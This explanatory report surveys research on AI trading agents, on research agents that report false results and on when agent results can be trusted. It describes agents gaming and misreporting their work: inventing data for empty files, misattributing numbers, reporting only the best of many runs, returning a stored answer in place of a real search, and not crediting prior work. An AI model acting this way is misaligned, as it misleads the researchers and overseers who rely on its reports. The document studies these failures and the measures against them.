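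Limits enforced outside the model avoid some of this difficulty because they work whichever version of the model is running. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent could only propose trades, and ordinary software checked its identity, mandate and approvals before releasing them. The software blocked all 36 unauthorised actions and allowed all 8 legitimate ones. An agent with similar rules in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36 unauthorised actions. The test was small and shows only that the mechanism works.

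Some agents are largely outside these rules. The Market Access Rule covers brokers' access to securities markets, not a program trading crypto futures on Hyperliquid. RTS 6 binds investment firms, and a private customer who connects an agent to a brokerage app is generally not one. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk, but the new guidance explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI.

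### What supervisors propose

Breeden doubts that human approval can fill these gaps, calling it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a person for every action an agent takes. A customer may be able to approve each trade if the agent trades twice a week, but not if it reconsiders its position every two minutes.

She raised the possibility of market-wide stops, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a stop could restrain a crowd of agents, which existing order checks miss, but it would also block people with good reasons to trade. The choice of trigger matters too, because the US pause for individual stocks failed to start in Wang and Saxena's false-report simulations.

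The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are working together to learn which designs make agents herd. Their Project Logos observes agents built on language models in a simulated market. Breeden said this kind of work could also test whether agents' goals can include public policy objectives, such as keeping markets stable.

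The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (November 2026) called for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing of AI agents. It cited recent incidents as evidence that agents are more likely to depart from their users' aims as they take on complex tasks with less human involvement. This advice covered agents across finance and did not create a new rule for trading.

American supervisors have also mostly relied on guidance. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond what a user authorized or intended. It said it expects firms to test and monitor agents and keep people involved. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by agents at registered brokerages. The same month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates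 financial regulators internationally, began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI.

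## How do research agents come to report false results?

Research agents report false results mainly because the papers they write do not match the work they did. An agent may attach a real number to the wrong experiment, describe a method it never ran, or report the best of many attempts as if it were the only one. Agents also invent data, particularly when the data they need are missing. How often this happens varies greatly between models.

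In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write 15 papers following up on recent work in physics, chemistry and related fields. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed to have done work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

### Where a research run goes wrong

In a fully automated run, an agent chooses a question, searches the literature, writes and runs code for an experiment, analyses the output, and writes a paper. Many systems then have the agent review its own draft. Each stage uses the previous stage's files, so an early mistake can carry through to the conclusion.

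Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, recorded failures at every stage. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, they gave the agent the existing knowledge and the open question, but not the published answer. Eight agents, each a different model in a scaffold, attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. An AI judge with access to the code, logs and data then checked all 800 runs for those patterns and found an average of about 16 per run. The table lists some of the most common.

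| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The experiment does not test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
| Search | The agent reads too little of the literature | 54.9% |
| Experiment | The code differs from the method in the paper | 72.1% |
| Experiment | The agent checks its method in a way that cannot fail | 69.0% |
| Analysis | The method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
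| Write-up | The paper overstates success and buries negative results | 78.1% |
| Self-review | The agent finds a serious flaw but keeps its conclusion | 82.5% |

These rates are approximate. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, about 85% of the judge's findings were correct, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts found.

In one run, an agent compared ways to forecast how much heating and cooling a building needs. Its simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%, and the agent opened its abstract with that figure. But the neural network had learned so little that it predicted barely better than a plain average would. The agent noticed this in its own review and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network by changing one line of code, but it changed neither the network nor the abstract.

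Other agents produced the right output without doing the research. One was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a set of equations. It found the exact solution to one of them in the task's documentation and submitted that without reading the training data. Another was supposed to search for a good error-correction design for a quantum computer. It wrote a real search program, but set it to skip the search and return a stored answer by default.

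### Experiments that isolate one fault at a time

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) ran controlled experiments on two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task because a model may have memorised a well-known dataset. The systems had to work out a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red", that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes.

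A researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy data. To see whether research agents do this, Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. The only clue to difficulty was the best previous score on each dataset. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

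In another experiment, Luo and colleagues looked for data leakage, which here means using the test answers during training. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a system that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system had used the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 exceeded those limits in 5 of 20 runs, and reported a perfect score in three of them, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made itself. Its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory made similar replacements in two runs and did not disclose either.

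Luo and colleagues tested for misuse of measures by defining two equally valid versions of accuracy. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes, the other to strings with many different colours. The researchers could lower the score on either measure by corrupting chosen test labels. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 favoured the more flattering measure, but their choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs. When they listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 16 of 40 runs and reported something else.

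### Choosing the best result afterwards

The remaining fault that Luo and colleagues studied is selection after the fact, which means running many analyses and reporting the one that came out best. Suppose an agent tests 20 drugs that do nothing. It uses the usual 5% threshold, so each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false "finding" is

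1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

or 64%. A reader who sees all 20 results will expect about one false alarm, but a reader who sees only the successful test will probably believe it. If the agent says how many tests it ran, the reader can correct for them. Dividing the threshold by 20, to 0.25%, brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%.

Choosing the best-scoring method from many also inflates the reported score. Suppose 20 methods would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and the agent tests each on 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 points. If the methods make unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 will score nearly 73% on average, but only about 70% on new questions.

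Machine-learning researchers guard against this by choosing a method on one set of data, called the validation set, and using the test set only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues checked whether the two systems followed this practice. Each system has a component that picks the most promising of several experiments. The researchers gave it five experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A component that ignored test scores would have made the same choice both times.

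| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training and validation, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training and validation, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let the test scores influence their choice, but the influence is much stronger in The AI Scientist v2. A developer could prevent this by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen.

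Both systems date from 2025, but newer agents also report results selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once Epoch AI removed the improper selection.

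The same thing can happen in economics. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes agents that re-analysed Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. The agents' p-values clustered just below 0.05, the usual threshold for publishing a finding. Most of the clustering came from trying alternative analyses, such as different ways of counting employees. How much an agent did this depended on the model and the context.

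An agent can also slant its conclusion without changing its analysis. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose, from defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, but one agent's written verdict on the hypothesis flipped.

### Inventing data when there are none

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested what agents do when they cannot complete a task honestly. Each of its 33 tasks contained a trap, such as an empty data file or a missing key for a service the agent had to use. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. Seven models attempted every task in the same simple scaffold, for 231 runs in all.

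The models committed clear misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Including runs with less serious flaws raises the figure to 34.2%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a sensor data file that had column headings but no readings. It reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. In another, Qwen3.5 had no key for the service it was supposed to use, so it wrote a fake reply from the service, with a message number, and analysed that.

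Consistent with Luo and colleagues' results, no model used test answers improperly or picked only the measures that made its results look good. The models seem to have learned the familiar rules of data analysis better than they have learned to stop when a task is impossible.

The 34.2% does not describe ordinary use, however, because the instructions forbade the agents to stop, ask questions or report failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the three missing-data tasks with and without those orders. With them, the models passed off made-up data as real in 13 of 63 runs. Without them, they did so in only 2 of 63. But they made up data about equally often, in 36 runs with the orders and 35 without. The orders therefore affected whether the models admitted to making up data, but not whether they did it. (The paper's abstract says that all seven models made up data in the missing-data tasks, but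 these counts come to about 57% of runs.)

The rates for particular traps are rough because each kind of trap had only three tasks and the researchers graded the runs themselves.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent with a folder full of real results tends to make a different mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues went back to the papers from *Into the Unknown* to find out whether the false numbers were made up or misattributed, meaning they were real but belonged to another experiment, measure or run.

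Researchers compared 256 numbers from 18 papers with the agents' own files. Forty-five were settings or other non-results. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 came from the wrong one, and 6 had no source in the files. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were misattributed, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose their sample. The other six may not be fabrications either, since an agent could have calculated a number without saving it or taken it from an earlier paper.

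One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score came from the competing method. Another reported that a technique increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but in the agent's files 1.57 was a time in seconds. Other papers reported the result of a single run as an average of several, or a standard deviation as a mean. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files will miss nearly all such errors.

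Descriptions of methods had similar errors. When the benchmark's AI judge checked whether a paper matched its code, it found a mismatch 52% of the time. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Checks for blatant cheating, such as typing a result directly into the code, found it only about 1% of the time.

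Misattribution may be less dominant elsewhere. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, whose researchers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. The kind of false result an agent reports probably depends heavily on what it has to work with. Yang and colleagues' missing-data tasks gave agents almost nothing real to report, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* could run experiments and usually did.

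### Explanations that the data contradict

An agent can also report a correct result and explain it falsely. *Position* (Eulig, 2026) gave agents a physics simulation in which particles pass a light detector buried in ice. The agents had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. In 4 of 20 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 by two Gemini 2.5 models (four attempts each), the result held up under the conditions the agent had tested, but the agent defended it with a claim that its own data contradicted.

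Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake. Each measured the share of an event's light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of its duration. At a distance of 10 metres, the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But electron events produced about eight times as much light, including a few late flashes that made the event last longer, so most of the light fell in the first quarter even without a sharp burst. When Eulig counted only the light that arrived within a billionth of a second of the first flash, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons. The agents had the data to check this but did not.

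An agent can pass an honesty test by rejecting a false claim in its instructions and still fail to check its own claims. Eulig included a false claim about electrons in another Claude agent's instructions, and the agent rejected it because it contradicted the data. The agent then defended its own measure by saying that light from muons spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7.

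Eulig judged the explanations himself, and all of them came from one simulation. The experiment shows that this failure happens in two families of models, but not how common it is.

### What causes the failures

One explanation is that training rewards models for finishing, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer a complete and cheerful report to an admission of failure. Yang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the models still made up data after the researchers removed the orders to finish. The researchers did not change how any model was trained, so they could not test the explanation directly. The explanation also fits the most common pattern in Fei and colleagues' runs, in which the agent writes down a serious flaw and then ignores it. The agent has kept track of the flaw, but nothing makes it act on what it wrote.

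Fei and colleagues blame the models rather than the scaffolds, because all eight agents failed in similar ways. But their experiment can't separate the effects of the two, because each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight used the same one, Claude Code.

Agents may misattribute numbers because they lose track of their files and runs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents take a machine-learning idea all the way to a paper, three of which failed. As the projects grew, the coding agent made up new settings instead of looking up the agreed ones, and misused functions it had written earlier. In one project, training ran into time limits with 1% of the steps complete, and the agent replaced the planned design with a simpler and more familiar one.

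The agents still reported success. Trehan and Chopra traced this partly to the agents that evaluated the experiments, which read the coding agent's optimistic summaries rather than the raw logs. In one case, the agents went on to test a hypothesis even though the method they were comparing against performed 95% below its published level. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth attempt, but only after a person noticed faulty output that the agents had missed.

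In *Into the Unknown*, longer runs were not linked to worse papers once Alfaqeeh and colleagues took account of which agent did the work and on which task, which counts against the idea that long projects cause the confusion. The median run took 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity check and 9.2 hours for papers that failed, but the slower agents were also less accurate, in short runs as well as long ones. Confusion could still explain the errors, because poorly labelled files could confuse an agent even in a short run. Some misattributions, such as the time in seconds, also don't obviously benefit the agent, which suggests confusion rather than an attempt to look successful.

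A third possible cause is that models learn mostly from papers in which the main idea worked, because scientists rarely publish failed experiments. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents reproduce and amplify the inflated results of human science. The clustering of p-values below 0.05 is what one would expect whether a model is imitating published papers or aiming to report a success. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train similar models with and without records of failed work, which none of these studies did.

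There is also evidence that agents can report negative results honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Seven of 11 people surveyed expected the agent to search for a significant result or pick out favourable ones. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. The researchers who wrote the original submissions still rejected both of the agents' papers, because the agents had made little progress on the questions.

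### What has reduced the failures

Checks that can block or change a report have worked better than self-review alone. Ding and colleagues describe an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. Its claims matched the verified results only after its developer added software checks that each claim had to pass. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, assistant agents misreported results five times. The lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five errors before the final draft. Fei and colleagues' agents also found many of their own flaws, but nothing required them to revise the paper.

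Instructions to finish a task no matter what are easy to remove, and removing them made models much more open about making up data, but it does not give the reader real data.

Telling an agent to question itself has had mixed results. Eulig tried a five-step procedure that included challenging the conclusions and tying them to specific results. With Claude, false explanations fell from 3 of 5 attempts to none of 5. With Gemini, they appeared in both attempts that used the procedure and in neither of the two open-ended attempts, although one of the open-ended attempts produced a wrong result. The procedure also told the agents which distances to test, which may partly explain Claude's improvement.

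To reduce misattribution, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that software copy numbers into the paper from clearly labelled result files, instead of having the model retype them. They expect this to prevent most of the errors they saw, but did not test it. Trehan and Chopra kept settings in one shared file and had the coding agent log every session. They found this useful, but the agents had more to keep track of as the logs and other files accumulated.

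### How much the models differ

The table gives the best and worst results in three of the studies.

| Failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear misconduct on impossible tasks (Yang and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 1 of 33 | Kimi 2.5 Pro: 12 of 33 |
| Invented results (Fei and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5: 3 of 100 | Qwen3.7-Max: 36 of 100 |
| Invented sources or evidence (Fei and colleagues) | GLM-5.2: 13 of 100 | GPT-5 mini: 61 of 100 |
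| Paper fails the integrity check (*Into the Unknown*) | GPT-6 Astra: 4 of 15 | Six of the nine agents: 15 of 15 |

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Claude Opus 4.8 seldom invented results in Fei and colleagues' tasks, but all 15 of its papers failed the check in *Into the Unknown*.

Fei and colleagues found that claims unsupported by the agent's own files were about equally common in all eight agents. They predicted that stronger models would still make such claims, because the agents can already compare a paper with its files but don't. The judge found no mismatch between paper and code in any of GPT-6 Astra's papers, which counts against that prediction.

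GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own work. To check this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Claude passed 12 of them, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 6, but both rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. The researchers also wrote a simple program, without an AI model, that matches numbers to their sources. On average, it confirmed 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in those of OpenAI's other agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. However, it could check only four of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers.

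## When can a research agent's result be relied on, and when should it be withheld?

People can rely on a research agent's result once something other than the agent has checked it. The quality of that check depends on the field. A computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, while a claim about a drug may need months of laboratory work. Even a correct result may be worth withholding for a time if it would help attackers before anyone could prepare a defence.

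### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent's work takes 20 steps, and each succeeds 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one run in three contains a failure. To raise that chance to 95%, each step would have to succeed 99.7% of the time. Checking each step is easier. If a checker catches nine failures in ten and the agent retries each caught step once, all 20 steps succeed about 95% of the time with the same 98% success rate per attempt.

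Similarly, a finished report that makes 100 statements with 80% accuracy contains 20 unmarked errors. A reader who checks ten statements at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one error, but will find only two of the 20 on average. If a conclusion depends on five of these statements, the chance that all five are true is about one in three.

That 80% is close to the measured accuracy of Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research agent. In *Kosmos*, the company's researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to test each one without seeing the code or papers behind it. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

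| Basis of the statement | Statements | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was weakest at interpretation, which is often what a customer most wants from a report. The sample included only 19 interpretive statements, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

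One Kosmos run shows how an agent can calculate correctly but draw a conclusion its data can't support. Kosmos received data on the chemistry of cooled mouse brains and reproduced the measurements of a then-unpublished study almost exactly. Like the original team, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then tried to rule out that they were also making new ones from scratch, which the data could not settle because they recorded amounts at one moment, not rates of production. Checking only the arithmetic would not have revealed this error.

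Edison's own assumptions give a rough estimate of how long checking everything would take. The company allows two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper, so redoing the 55 analyses and reading one paper for each of the 28 literature statements would take 117 hours, or 39 hours per report. A run produces three or four reports and, by Edison's estimate, does about four months of expert work. Checking a run's reports would take up to a month, not including time to examine the interpretations.

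Newer general models also need close checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) graded six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

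These scores count items on a marking scheme, so they don't measure the share of true statements. A missing item can reflect a wrong interpretation of a correct figure, as in an earlier round that Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as 11 realistic tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, which GPT-6 Astra wrongly presented as a key finding about the models' abilities.

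Epoch now partly automates one job, basic chart-making. It dropped that job from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. A person can compare a simple chart with its data in about a minute, so the occasional failure is easy to catch.

### What can check the work

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) ranks the available checks from strongest to weakest, starting with formal verifiers and ending with a model's opinion of its own work. Formal verifiers are programs that accept only valid results, and the best ones are in mathematics.

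A mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program at Lean's core then checks whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It rejects the whole proof if any step fails, regardless of who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

AI systems now produce machine-checkable proofs of very hard theorems. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Claude Fable 5.2 built such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Andrew Wiles had already proved that theorem in the 1990s, but the method also works for open problems. In November 2026, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis,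 wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, for example, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. A careless formal version of a theorem can therefore be true even if the intended theorem is false. Someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

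Experimental science has no equivalent. To replicate a laboratory result, another team must obtain the materials, repeat the procedure and often wait for cells or animals to grow, which can take months. Robots can speed up an experiment without making its interpretation any more reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned whether it had identified them correctly.

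Agents and other AI systems also produce claims faster than laboratories can test them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites a study that compared 74 experimentally determined structures with the predictions of AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape of the proteins right but often misplaced the molecules that bind to them, and drug designers particularly need to know where those molecules go. Science already had a backlog of claims to check before AI, and in a 2015 project that Mo also cites, researchers replicated only 36% of the psychology studies they tested.

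### Citations that lead nowhere

Checking a claim about the literature means opening the source. This is quick for one claim, but people often skip it, and some of the sources turn out not to exist. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported in January 2026 that it had scanned the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of them. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers. The organisers replied that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings. That is true, but an invented one does show that nobody opened the source.

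Consultants have made the same mistake in work for governments. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report on Australia's welfare compliance system. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of a language model and kept the recommendations. Even if those recommendations were sound, a minister reading the original could not tell which of them had real support.

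Fabrications like these may become rarer. After early access to Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in its abilities were no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. But this is one experienced user's impression. In the tests described in the previous section, Fei and colleagues found invented sources or evidence in at least 13% of runs with slightly older models.

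Software can catch an invented reference by looking it up in a database, but it is much harder to detect when a real paper does not support the claim it is cited for. Every statement in a Kosmos report cites a paper or an analysis, yet scientists who checked its statements about the literature could not confirm about 18% of them.

### AI reviewers are too easily satisfied

Models can overrate the work of other models. This matters for peer review because major AI conferences receive tens of thousands of submissions, more than qualified people can review carefully, which makes it tempting to use models instead. For *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues had an agent write papers with made-up results, without running any real experiments. AI reviewers often scored these papers high enough for acceptance, sometimes after noting signs of fabrication themselves.

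Newer models are also poor judges in some settings. Hong found that the models in the November test preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that has the same model write and approve a report may learn little from the approval. Asking the model to reconsider doesn't reliably help. Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. That finding concerns older models, but most new systems in the survey use an external check, such as running code.

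Reviewers of any kind do better if they can see more than the paper. Mo cites experiments by Luo and colleagues on choosing favourable datasets and results. Luo and colleagues concluded that these faults were easy to miss in the finished paper and that finding them required the code and logs.

### A true result with a disputed origin

Checking that a result is true doesn't establish who found it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered a new enzyme system. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, describes an unusual viral DNA pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

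Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the viral DNA pattern Claude found "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he had described the pattern in his doctoral research. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the team had been sharing its research with Claude.

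Claude might have learned of the pattern from the team's conversations, but Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The two groups may also have found the pattern independently. Kosmos's mouse-brain run shows how closely an agent can match unpublished work when it starts from the same data.

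A complete record of the instructions people gave the agents would help test Mestre's suggestion, and an outside audit of Claude's training data could test Anthropic's denial. The resemblance alone doesn't show that anyone copied. The dispute still matters to a young scientist, whose career may depend on being first.

Transcripts can also show when an agent's result draws on earlier work it doesn't credit. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes further results from InnovationEval, which tests whether agents can invent a better way to train models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding a published technique called SDPO, and did not mention SDPO or credit any earlier work. But its transcript showed it searching the code for "SDPO". Two older agents also barely acknowledged existing methods, even where their own reasoning showed they had built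 on them.

Most developers don't describe a safeguard against this. Of the 24 working research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, only 38% had a stated method for checking whether a result was new. Such a check would not have helped Mestre, because a literature search can't find unpublished work.

### Correct results that could do harm

Some results are correct, new and dangerous to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said that they had informed the US government and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat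 to the public. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

People need to know a system is weak before they can replace it, which is one reason to disclose attacks. In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, that one researcher had found with Claude. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Disclosure was easy here because nobody had deployed HAWK. If millions of devices had depended on it, replacing it could have taken years, and attackers would have had the published method in the meantime.

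Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks work and whether the companies are right that the public faces no immediate threat. And those who keep a weakness secret can exploit it, which is a concern when an intelligence agency is among them.

Someone else may also discover a withheld result. If other teams have, between them, a 5% chance each month of rediscovering a withheld attack, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes a related argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

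The case for withholding a result is that it can still be published later, whereas publication can't be undone and attackers may act faster than defenders. Someone who has stored encrypted messages can read them as soon as an attack becomes practical, and no later repair will protect those messages. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether a defence exists, how long it will take to put in place, and how soon others are likely to find the attack.

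The standard compromise in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells whoever can repair the fault and publishes after a deadline, often 90 days. The deadline presses them to make the repair and stops secrecy from becoming permanent. Cryptographic standards may need a longer deadline because so many organisations have to change their systems.

This works less well in biology, where no update can protect everyone from a dangerous pathogen. Companies have mostly responded by restricting models. Anthropic's safety policy has one threshold for models that could help someone make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Linford reports that Anthropic released Fable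 5.2 to all paying customers but limited Mythos, its less restricted counterpart, to vetted groups.

It is hard to tell how much a model would help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. But the trial tested novices using mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence of how much a newer model could help an expert.

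Thresholds like Anthropic's also apply to a model's general capabilities, so a scientist can't use them to decide whether to publish a particular finding. A model below every threshold could still help a skilled team find something dangerous. Laboratories that use research agents therefore need rules for publishing results as well as rules for models.

### What a trustworthy result requires

Someone who wants others to rely on an agent's result should meet five requirements:

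1. Software keeps a log of every instruction, output and experiment as the agent works, including the failures.
2. The researchers release the code and data with the paper, along with the exact model version and settings.
3. An independent person or team re-runs the work, more than once if the outcome depends on chance.
4. A named person takes responsibility for checking each part that an agent contributed.
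5. The organisation decides before the run who will judge whether a result is dangerous, whom they will tell, and when they will review any decision to withhold it.

The first four largely follow Mo, who argues that reputation and the threat of sanctions help keep human scientists honest but do not constrain an agent. Current practice falls well short. According to *Autonomous Research Agents*, developers released the code for 83% of the 24 systems, but only 38% came with the execution records or random seeds needed to repeat a run. (A seed is the starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable.) Of the nine systems that could run the whole research cycle on their own, only one had an outside check built into the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

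Meeting these requirements takes time and money, and detailed logs can expose patients' data or trade secrets. To save reviewers' time, Mo proposes automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and of anything the software flags, and full review for high-stakes claims. The samples have to be large because a check of ten statements finds so few errors.

Naming a responsible person also achieves little if that person has too much to check. At 39 hours per report, someone working full-time could check about four Kosmos reports a month, so a scientist who signs 40 in that time cannot have examined them all properly.

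Letting others check a result conflicts with withholding it when the result is dangerous, because a full log of how an agent broke a cipher is also a set of instructions for breaking it. The finder can give a few independent reviewers restricted access to the log, code and data instead of publishing them. The reviewers can publicly confirm that the attack works and say how urgently people need to replace the cipher, without revealing the method.

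## When does a creative agent copy a work or a person?

A creative agent copies a work when its output reproduces a substantial part of the author's expression, usually because the model memorised the work in training. Courts disagree about whether a model that can do this contains a copy even if it never outputs one. An agent can copy a person's face, body or voice without memorising anything, because a user can supply a photograph or recording. The person harmed is then usually someone other than the user, and copyright seldom helps them.

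### How researchers measure memorisation

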